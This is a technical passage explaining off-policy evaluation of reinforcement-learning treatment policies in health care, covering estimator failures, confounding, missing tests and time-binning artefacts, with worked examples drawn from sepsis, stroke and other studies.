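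Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect of poor calibration, first in a simple simulated navigation task with 15 steps. An average error of 0.06 in the behaviour probabilities could produce an error of more than 50% in the estimated value. Small errors compound because each episode's weight is the product of its per-step ratios. If the true probability is 0.20 at each step and the model gives 0.26, each ratio is 23% too low, and after 15 steps the episode has about 2% of its proper weight.

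They then modelled clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis. They compared each model's predicted probabilities with how often clinicians chose each combination for the 150 most similar patients. They measured the difference as the share of probability that would have to move between combinations to make the two match. For a neural network, the difference was 0.21 among the least ill patients and 0.43 among the most ill, for whom there were fewer records. For a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from similar patients, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.21.

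This comparison favours the nearest-neighbour model, because the reference used the same approach. In a second test without that problem, Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups, treated the clinicians' behaviour in one group as the new policy, and estimated its value from the other group. They could then check the estimate against the first group's actual returns. With a random split, weighted importance sampling had a mean squared error of 2.48 using the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 using the neural network. But the clinicians' behaviour was nearly the same in both groups, so this test was much easier than evaluating a policy that departs from usual care.

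### Fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation

*Fitted Q evaluation* needs no weights. It repeats the regression from fitted Q-iteration but replaces the maximum in the target with the new policy's own choice:

target = r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the actions in the next state. Once Q stops changing, the estimate is the average of Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) over the patients' first states.

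Fitted Q evaluation doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it doesn't systematically select overestimated values. But the policy may already favor actions that were overestimated during training, and a second regression on similar data can repeat the error. In the earlier example, a straight line through the outcomes of zero and one unit of insulin gave the untried two-unit dose a value of 2. Fitted Q evaluation with the same kind of line would give 2 again. The estimate also varies little from sample to sample because every patient contributes to the regression, so the confidence interval can be narrow even when the estimate is badly wrong.

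Evaluating a policy in a simulator built from the records carries the same risk. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, where survival scored 100 and death −100 before discounting, the clinicians' policy was worth about 30. A policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50 if patients stayed as long as usual. In the simulator, the learned policy was worth about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

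*Doubly robust* estimation starts with the model's estimate and uses weighted episodes to correct it. For each patient it computes

V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ · wₜ · [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

and averages the results. V(s₀) is the fitted value of the patient's first state, and wₜ is the weight up to step t. The bracket measures how far the model's prediction for that step was from what happened.

In an example with one decision and 1,000 patients, 200 patients received the policy's action, and each has a weight of 5. The model predicts a return of 0.8 for that action, but those 200 patients averaged 0.5. The correction is 200 × 5 × (0.5 − 0.8) / 1,000, or −0.3, which lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.5. Correct weights can therefore fix a bad model's estimate, and bad weights do little harm if the model is right, because its errors average zero. The method is called doubly robust for this reason, but it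 fails when both the weights and the model are wrong. In longer episodes, the correction also depends on fewer patients. By the fifth decision in the table above, there would usually be none left, and the rest of the estimate would come from the model alone.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a policy in which a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes treatments and a learned value function chooses among eight of them. Returns ranged from −1 for death to 1 for survival. On 500 held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' value, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size was only 1.9, and a single patient had two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues also resampled the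 patients without refitting the models, so the interval omits uncertainty in the fitted models.

Pei and colleagues' control experiments give more reason for doubt. They trained a small neural network to copy the clinicians, so its true value should be close to the clinicians' value, which they estimated at about 0.67. Fitted Q evaluation gave 0.583, but the doubly robust estimate was −0.481, with an interval from −0.819 to 0.896. Another control policy had a doubly robust estimate of 1.136, although no true return can exceed 1. They publish all these diagnostics and state that their values are not changes in mortality. The evidence does not establish that their policy is better than the clinicians'.

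They also report that fitted Q evaluation agrees with their main result, but the doubly robust estimate starts from the same fitted Q, so the two can share its errors. Researchers now commonly report several estimators together. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four. Disagreement among the estimators is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, and Zhao advises treating agreement as a diagnostic that does not remove the assumptions the estimators share.

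### Choosing among many policies

Researchers usually train many policies with different settings and keep the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is too high on average, for the same reason that the highest of several dose estimates is. If 96 policies have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.25 on average. When the policies do differ, the highest estimate is likely to be high partly because the policy is better and partly because of error. Policies that differ most from what the clinicians did tend to have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to be chosen by luck.

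Tang and Wiens used a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value, to test how well estimators rank policies. They trained 96 policies and repeated the experiment ten times. The rank correlation between estimated and true values, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, averaged 0.89 for fitted Q evaluation, 0.74 for weighted importance sampling and 0.64 for a weighted doubly robust estimator. It was below 0.3 for the Q-function from training. The policy that the doubly robust estimator ranked first was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best available, on a scale from −1 to 1. With every estimator, the five highest-ranked policies nearly always included one close to the best.

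Fitted Q evaluation is slow because it requires a new series of regressions for each policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using weighted importance sampling to make a shortlist and fitted Q evaluation to rank it. With a shortlist of 24, this chose slightly better policies than fitted Q evaluation alone, with less computation. But they tested the estimators on ideal data from a simulator, with 10,000 episodes in which a random policy tried all eight actions everywhere and there were no hidden causes. Hospital records have neither advantage, so the estimators may rank differently on them.

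The usual way to guard against overestimating the chosen policy's value is to choose the policy on one set of patients and estimate its value on another. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a careful version of this procedure in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Their policy decided each day whether a patient should receive a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. The study covered 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital, with admissions from 2015 to 2018 used to develop the policy and those from 2019 kept for the final test.

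A setting can score well on a single split of the development data by luck, so Lee and colleagues made ten random splits. On each split, they trained policies with many combinations of settings, including different ways of grouping patients into states, and estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling. They rejected settings whose effective sample size was below a cutoff, combined the results across the splits, and retrained the policy with the best settings on all the development data. The final policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 of its 60 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome. It recommended what most clinicians did in 22 others and the less common choice in the remaining two.

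| | All 2019 stays | Stays that reached either of the two divergent states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |
| Estimated mortality, clinicians | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality, learned policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 95% interval for the reduction, percentage points | −0.03 to 1.05 | 0.38 to 2.75 |

The effective sample sizes are far larger than those of the learned policies in the sepsis studies because there were only two actions and at most eight days of decisions, and each step's importance ratio was 1 in states where the policy deferred. Without deferral, every policy's effective sample size was below 10% of the number of validation patients. With deferral but only one data split and one way of defining states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians' 6.2%.

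The interval for all patients just includes zero, so the result is borderline. The larger estimated benefit comes from two states in which clinicians gave the drug about a third of the time and the policy always recommended it. Those patients had somewhat impaired kidneys, which may explain the clinicians' caution. If the clinicians chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record, the test year would contain the same bias as the training years. Lee and colleagues therefore present the estimate as a way to find policies worth studying prospectively.

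Researchers can compare many more policies than their data can support. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, evaluated 138,240 policies for setting a ventilator's oxygen level and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. They used 1,118 Dutch intensive care admissions for covid-19 and kept 30% of them for testing. Admissions lasted 12.8 days on average and the policies acted hourly, so an average admission involved about 307 decisions. Even if clinicians took a policy's preferred action 99% of the time, only about 5% of admissions that long would match the policy at every decision.

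The first evaluation selected 17,182 policies. Roggeveen and colleagues then scored these again after changing how much the reward depended on short-term gas exchange and how much on final results such as survival and length of stay, and 44% failed. This second evaluation is a useful filter because a policy that looks better only under one arbitrary weighting is a poor candidate. But it does little to detect errors in the data or the estimator, because every version of the reward uses the same patients. One model that scored in the top tenth and passed the second evaluation still consistently undervalued one combination of high oxygen and moderately high pressure. Roggeveen and colleagues found this bias by inspecting the model's values for each action, and they conclude that off-policy evaluation alone is not enough.

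### Information lost before evaluation

Some errors come from how researchers summarise patients before any estimator runs. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients into 100 states with a standard clustering program, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points. Policies learned from the new groupings agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When two policies disagree, the clustering gives no way to tell which recommendation, if either, is best for the patient.

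Data from more patients cannot always solve the problem, as Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove for a single decision in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Suppose a dataset merges two equally common groups of patients under one description. Clinicians could tell the groups apart, and gave fluid to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The new policy gives fluid to everyone. In the merged data, 82% of patients who received fluid survived.

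That figure is consistent with different results for the policy. If fluid leads to 90% survival in group A and 50% in group B, the treated patients average 82%, but the policy would achieve 70%. If the rates are 80% and 90%, the treated patients again average 82%, but the policy would achieve 85%. A larger sample would measure the 82% more precisely without showing which case is true. By the theorem, the data determine a policy's value, whatever the outcomes are, exactly when π(a|h)/μ(a|h) is the same for every patient history h merged into a record. Here the ratio is 1.25 for group A and 5 for group B, so the data don't meet this condition.

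A dataset therefore only has to preserve the details that change the weights. Lee, Zou and Kosorok illustrate this with minute-by-minute step counts from HeartSteps, a trial of phone prompts to walk. A later version of the trial used a threshold of 150 steps in the preceding 40 minutes. When they grouped the minutes into five-minute blocks, they could no longer tell at 6.4% to 6.9% of time points whether a person was below the threshold. With half-hour blocks, they could not tell at 33% to 51% of time points. Adding back the 40-minute total resolved every case. They did not test treatment records, but sepsis researchers also merge histories when they reduce a patient's condition to a cluster or a four-hour summary.

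### What common claims leave unproved

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in health care, describes evaluation as largely inconsistent across studies. Papers combine estimated returns, comparisons with clinicians' choices, and plots of mortality, and each kind of evidence supports a different conclusion.

A higher estimated return means that the policy should collect more reward if the estimator's assumptions hold. It does not show that they hold or that the reward measures what matters to patients. Some papers convert the return into a mortality rate, which is easier to understand but no better supported. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, fitted the relation between estimated value and recorded deaths under the clinicians' policy. If the new policy's estimated value is too high, the mortality rate calculated from it will be too low.

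Agreement with clinicians makes a policy easier to evaluate and less likely to recommend something untried. It does not show that the policy is better, since perfect agreement would mean no change in care. Any benefit or harm comes from the decisions where the policy and clinicians differ, so a policy could agree with clinicians 95% of the time and still be dangerously wrong in the other 5%.

The third claim is that mortality was lower where clinicians happened to follow the policy. This difference can appear even when treatment has no effect. Suppose the policy recommends a low dose for all of the same 800 mild and 200 severe patients, and clinicians give that dose to 90% of the mild patients and 10% of the severe ones. Mortality is then about 6% where clinicians agree with the policy and 43% where they disagree, only because most of the severe patients are in the second group.

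Papers often support a learned policy with a plot of mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. The curve is U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues produced such a plot for their learned policy, then drew the same plots for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. Both also gave U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most doses the policies could recommend were close to zero on the plot's scale, so the horizontal axis mainly showed how much treatment the patient had received.

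## When does a treatment look good or bad because of who received it?

The misleading mortality curves are an example of *confounding*, the distortion that results when an analysis does not account for something that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, describe the problem for fluids in sepsis. Severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse because they were sicker, so early fluids can appear harmful. A policy learned from such records may withhold a treatment that works, and off-policy evaluation on the same records may score the mistake as an improvement.

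### A helpful drug that appears harmful

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same disease, and its doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases. At each level of severity, the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
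| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowered mortality at both levels of severity. But 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated, so mortality was nearly twice as high in the treated group.

If the state leaves out severity, the learner can use only the bottom row. With survival scored as 1 and death as 0, it estimates a value of 0.67 for the drug and 0.82 for no drug, so the policy withholds the drug from everyone. Mortality under this policy would be 30%, because half of the severe patients and a tenth of the mild ones would die without the drug. Importance sampling with the same state gives every untreated patient a weight of 2 and estimates the policy's mortality at 18%, which is lower than the hospital's actual 25.5%. Giving the drug to everyone would reduce mortality to 22.5%.

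Including severity in the state corrects the estimate. Doctors left 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones untreated, so an untreated severe patient has a weight of 5 and an untreated mild patient a weight of 1.25. The weighted deaths total 10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60 out of 200 patients, or 30%.

Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. If doctors reserve a harsh drug for patients who seem strong enough to tolerate it, those patients may do well whether or not the drug works.

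### When treatment changes severity

When doctors make a sequence of treatment decisions, a patient's severity both influences treatment and is affected by it. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* (Rop, Maposa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HIV. Before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only when a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, fell below a threshold. The drugs raised the count, and the new count affected both later treatment and later health. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the same loop for methotrexate in rheumatoid arthritis. Disability predicts which patients get the drug and which survive, and the drug reduces disability.

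Ordinary regression cannot handle a loop in which treatment changes a measurement that then guides later treatment. Suppose an early course of treatment works entirely by raising the CD4 count, and doctors use the new count to decide on a second course. If the regression omits the new count, its estimate of the second course's effect is confounded. If it includes the new count, it compares patients with equal counts, which hides the benefit of the first course because that course works only by raising the count. This comparison can also add bias, because a patient who took the drug and still has a low count may have some other serious problem that an untreated patient with the same count does not.

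Epidemiologists solve this with *g-methods*, which adjust for each decision using only the history up to that point. One weights patients by the inverse probability of the treatment they received at each step, much as importance sampling does. Another, the g-formula, predicts how patients would progress under a chosen treatment rule. Fitted Q evaluation similarly uses the second CD4 count to judge the second course, then includes the resulting value when judging the first course, so the first course gets credit for raising the count. Offline reinforcement learning can therefore handle the feedback between treatment and severity, provided each state contains the information clinicians based their decisions on.

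*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the state omits something that affects both treatment and outcome, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Errors in the importance ratios multiply, as they do when the model of the clinicians is poorly calibrated. If clinicians respond to how well a patient looks and the state leaves this out, patients who look well can get far too much weight, and the policy then gets credit for their good prospects.

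### The conditions for a causal reading

Researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to treatment only under two conditions, which importance sampling also requires. Here h is a patient's recorded history, μ is the behaviour policy and π is the new policy.

- **No unrecorded common causes.** Among patients with the same h, the clinician's choice does not depend on anything else that affects later states or rewards. Namkoong and colleagues use the usual technical name, *sequential ignorability*.
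- **Overlap.** Clinicians sometimes took every action that the new policy would take in comparable patients. In symbols, μ(a|h) > 0 wherever π(a|h) > 0.

Namkoong and colleagues consider the assumption that no unrecorded cause affects both treatment and outcome almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown. Little of what clinicians learn by looking at patients and talking to them becomes a coded entry. Emergency department patients often have no earlier record at that hospital, so the data may lack other illnesses that complicate sepsis. No statistical test can confirm the assumption, as *gfoRmula*, which presents software for the g-formula, points out. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether the data contain everything that guides their decisions.

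Researchers can at least check overlap by counting how often clinicians took each action in similar patients. But describing patients in more detail leaves fewer of them comparable. If the hospital in the example added ten age bands and five levels of kidney function, it would divide its 20 untreated severe patients among 50 groups, and at least 30 of those groups would have no untreated patients.

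### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

In 2018 sepsis experiments, Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure how badly the organs are failing. This makes little clinical sense. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while the data lacked similar patients who went untreated. The learned policies therefore favored an option that clinicians rarely or never tried over treatments with known poor outcomes.

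Confounding and missing comparisons can both produce this recommendation. In the table above, severe patients appear in both columns, and the error comes entirely from leaving severity out of the state. Now suppose that the state includes severity and that doctors treated all 100 severe patients, of whom 40 died. The learner can correctly estimate the value of treating a severe patient as 0.6, but it has to extrapolate the value of not treating one because the records contain no such case. If it relies on the untreated mild patients, 90% of whom survived, it will recommend no treatment for severe patients.

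The error can arise even without a regression model. In a table of values, an action that nobody tried keeps its starting value, often zero. If survival scores 1, death scores −1 and 60% of treated patients die, treatment has an average value of −0.2, so an untried option still at zero ranks higher.

Recording severity corrects the first example, but it does not provide data on the patients missing from the second. A conservative method would prevent the extrapolation in the second example. It would not correct the first, because both choices are common in that example's records.

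Gottesman and colleagues' explanation suggests that the error came mainly from missing comparisons, since their data included measures of severity. Confounding may have added to it. Patients with the same SOFA score still differ, and if doctors give the most treatment to those who look worst, intensive treatment will seem less effective than it is. The experiments did not measure the two contributions separately.

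Limiting the available actions caused another error. When a learner could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. Gottesman and colleagues concluded that it had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well.

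### What a missing test reveals

Severity also affects which measurements exist. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, and test more often as disease gets worse. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this difference in 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three New York hospitals. Patients with severe disease (class 4 of a standard health rating) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A study that keeps only patients with plentiful data will therefore select sicker ones.

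Suppose 1,000 patients have identical vital signs, and doctors order a lactate test for the 200 who worry them. Lactate often rises when tissues lack oxygen. Of those 200, 60 die, compared with 40 of the other 800. Even if every test came back normal, a marker for "lactate measured" would separate patients with a 30% risk of death from those with a 5% risk. A policy could learn to start treatment whenever the marker is present, which would make it respond to the doctors' attention instead of the patient's physiology.

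Such a policy could fail as soon as testing habits change. If the hospital began testing everyone on arrival, the policy would treat the 800 lower-risk patients like the 200 who had worried their doctors. It would also do nothing for a deteriorating patient whom nobody had thought to test, even though advice would be most useful then. A policy that can order tests will also change what being tested indicates about a patient. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a company paper on chronic disease, points out that the policy partly controls how often a patient is measured.

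Deleting the marker is an incomplete solution. It may be the only record of a clinician's concern that also influenced treatment, in which case deleting it makes confounding worse. One compromise is to use the marker to estimate what clinicians would have done, but exclude it from the information the new policy uses to choose treatments.

Filling in missing values also requires an assumption about why they are missing. Rop and colleagues say that repeating the last measured value may be reasonable if that value was the latest information guiding treatment. For example, a clinician with no new lactate result had to rely on the old one. But the patient may have changed since then, so the repeated value describes what the clinician knew better than it describes the patient's condition. In their review of 68 articles on treatments that change over time, a third did not report how much data was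 missing, and only 14.5% tested how much their results depended on assumptions about the missing data.

### Apparent gains in stroke treatment

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) looked for confounding in a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in 2018. A policy chose among six options for preventing clots, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The state contained 421 features. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided this score by 6, so one point is worth about 0.167.

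Rhee first compared five algorithms with the same reward: conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning, a behavioural clone, and a decision transformer, which predicts actions from earlier states, actions and returns. None showed an improvement over the clinicians. Rhee then used different rewards to train conservative Q-learning on the main group of patients, and estimated each policy's gain by fitted Q evaluation. Two rewards produced a statistically significant gain.

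To test these gains, Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's disability at three months from 743 features that excluded treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation. Rhee then replaced disability in the reward with the difference between actual and predicted disability. A patient who scored 3 after a prediction of 4 now earned more reward than one who scored 2 after a prediction of 1. Rhee applied the same correction to a penalty for deterioration within 72 hours.

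| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Disability and early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Corrected disability | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Corrected disability, uncorrected deterioration | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

With both corrections, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. For disability after one year, the gain likewise fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004 in 35,744 patients. Rhee concludes that the uncorrected reward mostly measured how ill patients were at the start, and calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*.

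The largest three-month gain was only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale (p = 0.0002). Rhee takes one full point as the smallest difference that matters clinically. Such a small gain is a good reason not to claim that the policy improves care.

The evidence that confounding caused the apparent gain is weaker. Subtracting a prediction based only on starting characteristics shifts every policy's average score by the same amount, so with an exact evaluation, the gap between a given policy and the clinicians would stay the same. The gap could change because of confounding, if the 421 features in the state lacked relevant information that the 743 contained, but it could also change because of errors in the regression. The corrected reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for excellent recovery, and Rhee trained a new policy for each reward.

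The choice of the 743 features may also be a problem. Rhee describes them as baseline features, but the list of exclusions suggests that they include disability at discharge and length of stay. If so, the correction would subtract some of the benefit that treatment had produced by discharge. Rhee estimates that the correction removes at most 27% of a true effect, but that estimate assumes that treatment did not influence any of the features.

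The study also provides little evidence about long sequences, because 98.3% of the state features were practically the same at both decisions. The main clinical measurement that could change, a stroke severity score at 24 hours, was missing for about 80% of patients, and the reward counted each missing score as zero. Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, applied the corrections to only one of the five algorithms.

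### Responses to hidden causes

*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. One common measure is the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that the hidden cause would need with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the mortality table, RR is 33/18, or 1.83, so E is about 3.1. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients and raises mortality at least fivefold, so it is strong enough to explain the drug's apparent harm. Researchers without data on severity would have to judge whether a hidden cause that strong was plausible.

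E-values are harder to apply to a policy's estimated return because it is not a risk ratio. Rhee converted the gain of 0.0101 using its standard error and obtained an E-value of 18.4. This rose to 36 or 302 when Rhee assumed that more of the 15 repeated evaluations were independent. An E-value that depends so much on the precision of the estimate is not a useful measure of how strong a hidden cause must be to explain the gain.

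For sequences of decisions, Namkoong and colleagues limit how far a hidden cause can change the odds of each action, then calculate the worst return consistent with that limit. When hidden causes can affect every decision, even a small limit may allow too wide a range of returns to help choose a policy. They therefore also developed a method for cases where hidden causes affect only one decision. In a sepsis simulation, that decision was whether to start antibiotics on arrival, when undiagnosed heart failure might delay recognition of the infection. They assumed that clinicians then followed standard protocols based on recorded measurements. This may be reasonable for some treatments, but intensive care doctors also look at their patients before later decisions, so unrecorded observations may affect those decisions too.

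A *negative control* is an outcome that shares the treatment's hidden causes but that the treatment cannot affect. For example, researchers could estimate a policy's effect on a blood test taken before the first decision and left out of the state. Any apparent gain must come from bias or chance. The control must also have the same hidden causes as the real outcome, and finding no effect on one control does not rule out confounding by something else.

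A treatment with a known effect can serve as a similar check. Trials have shown that anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Yet when Rhee analysed recurrence directly and adjusted for recorded differences, the recurrence rate among patients with atrial fibrillation was about one percentage point higher in those who received anticoagulants than in those who did not. The adjustment had evidently failed to make the groups comparable. Rhee attributes the result mainly to the treated patients' more severe strokes, and the comparison group had only 527 people.

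An *instrument* changes which treatment patients receive, affects the outcome only through that treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Rhee tried each hospital's rate of anticoagulant prescribing as an instrument for 6,458 patients with atrial fibrillation. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but patients at hospitals with high and low rates differed significantly on 10 of 28 checks. Those hospitals may also have differed in other aspects of care, so Rhee rejected the estimate. Rhee also compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted new drug combinations. That method requires the hospitals' outcomes to have followed similar trends beforehand, and they had not. For a policy with many decisions, researchers would generally need a valid source of variation at every decision they wanted to study.

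*Randomisation* removes the link between treatment and hidden causes. The treatment probabilities are also known, so researchers do not have to estimate the behaviour policy. But randomisation requires consent and real uncertainty about which option is better, and it provides evidence only about the options included. If mortality is 30% without a drug and 22.5% with it, a trial needs about 540 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing a sequence of decisions requires more patients, because if a trial randomises patients equally between two doses at each of five decisions, only about one in 32 will match a given policy throughout. Randomising only the decisions where the policy and the clinicians disagree would use the patients more efficiently.

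## How do timestamps and time steps mislead a learned policy?

Even randomised data can mislead a learner if processing puts events in the wrong order. Hospital staff record measurements and treatments at irregular times, often minutes apart in a crisis and hours apart when a patient is stable. Most offline algorithms are built for equal time steps with one state and one action each, so researchers divide each stay into equal windows and summarise what happened in each one. This *binning*, or temporal resampling, can create a *dataset artefact*, a pattern that comes from how people gave care or recorded and processed the data, rather than from the effect of treatment.

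*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care, 43 of which used resampled data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and one modelled the actual intervals. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) traces the four-hour windows of sepsis research to the AI Clinician, an influential policy from 2018. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies it lists, ten used only four-hour windows, two used only one-hour windows, and one tried both.

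### One patient in a four-hour window

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at 08:00. A clinician starts a drug to raise it at 09:00, and at 11:00 the pressure is 75. A window from 08:00 to 12:00 records the state as a mean pressure of 65 and the action as "drug". But the clinician was responding to a pressure of 55, and the mean includes a reading taken two hours after the drug started, so the state already contains the drug's effect. This is a form of *look-ahead bias*, in which the state includes information that did not exist when the clinician made the decision.

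Time windows also hide when a treatment was given. Sun and Tang, for example, record the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window, so a drug started at 08:05 looks the same as one started at 11:55.

Shorter windows reduce the mixing but leave gaps. With one-hour windows, this patient has no reading between 09:00 and 11:00. Researchers often carry the last value forward, which gives 55 for both missing hours and makes the drug appear to have no effect for two hours. Drawing a straight line between the readings gives about 62 at 09:00 and 68 at 10:00. These values look more natural, but they depend on the 11:00 reading, so the earlier states contain information about the drug's later effect.

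### Why held-out patients do not expose the error

Look-ahead bias can reverse a treatment's apparent effect even without confounding. Suppose 200 patients have a pressure of 55 at 08:00, and a coin toss decides which 100 get the drug at 09:00. Of the treated patients, 60 respond and reach 75 by 11:00, and 6 of them die. The other 40 stay at 55, and 20 of them die. All 100 untreated patients stay at 55, and 40 of them die. The drug therefore reduces mortality from 40% to 26%.

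Four-hour windows turn these records into the following data.

| Mean pressure in the window | Drug | No drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 60 patients, 6 deaths (10%) | No patients |
| 55 | 40 patients, 20 deaths (50%) | 100 patients, 40 deaths (40%) |

The patients who responded now appear in a different state. At a pressure of 55, the learner compares only the treated patients who didn't respond with all the untreated patients, so the learned policy withholds the drug there. At the bedside, every patient has a pressure of 55 when the decision is due, so the policy would treat nobody and mortality would be 40%.

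Off-policy evaluation on the same kind of data would make this harmful policy look slightly better than the clinicians. In the processed records, the policy agrees with the clinicians for the 60 patients at 65, who each get a weight of 1, and for the 100 untreated patients at 55, who each get a weight of 1.4. The weighted deaths are 6 + 56 = 62 out of 200, or 31%, compared with actual mortality of 33% in the group. The effective sample size is 156 out of 200, which is too high to suggest a problem.

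Testing on new patients or using a larger sample does not help if researchers process the records in the same way, because the new data will also assign the drug's successes to the higher state. Like the merged histories that Lee and colleagues studied, the processed records have lost a distinction needed for evaluation. They no longer show whether a reading came before or after the drug.

In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) produced a similar reversal in a simulation. They generated a measurement that moved like a weight on a spring, hid four-fifths of the readings at random, and made an action more likely when recent readings were low. They then averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps and used a model to estimate the action's effect. To isolate the effect of averaging, they gave the model the correct value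 of everything else and kept the exact time of each action.

When the choice of action depended strongly on recent readings, the model with windows of 20 and 25 steps learned the opposite of the action's real effect. The error disappeared when the choice did not depend on the readings, and a model that used the original times did not make it. Schulam and Saria therefore describe the problem as a form of confounding, since averaging removes information that guided the choice of action. The coin-toss example shows that a window that includes later readings can also cause this error by biasing the comparison, regardless of how the clinicians chose.

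### Pairing each state with the next action

The usual correction is to take the state from one window and the action from the next. The readings from 08:00 to 12:00 are then paired with the treatment the patient receives from 12:00 to 16:00, so no reading in the state can come after the action. Tang and colleagues examine this kind of misalignment in *Off by a Beat* (2026). Sun and Tang build their datasets with the shifted pairing, as do Frost and colleagues.

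A policy trained with this shift cannot respond to the 08:00 reading until noon, which could be far too late for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. With windows of length Δ, the gap between a reading and the action paired with it ranges from 0 to 2Δ, and averages Δ if events are spread evenly. Four-hour windows therefore give an average gap of four hours and a maximum of eight.

Shifting the data can also create a new error, because clinicians often respond within the same window. Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 70 from 04:00 to 08:00. In the next window it drops to 55, a clinician starts a drug to raise it, and the average for that window is 65. The shifted data pair the start of the drug with a state of 70 and a next state of 65. The drug then seems to have lowered the pressure of a patient who did not need it, because the reading of 55 that prompted the treatment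 is counted as part of its result.

| How the row is built | State beside the start of the drug | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same four-hour window | 65 | Average from 12:00 to 16:00 |
| Previous four-hour window | 70 | 65 |
| Previous one-hour window | 55 | 55 (carried forward) |

With one-hour windows, the shift works for this patient because the reading and the start of the drug fall on opposite sides of 09:00. If the clinician had started the drug at 08:20, the shifted one-hour data would have reversed the order too.

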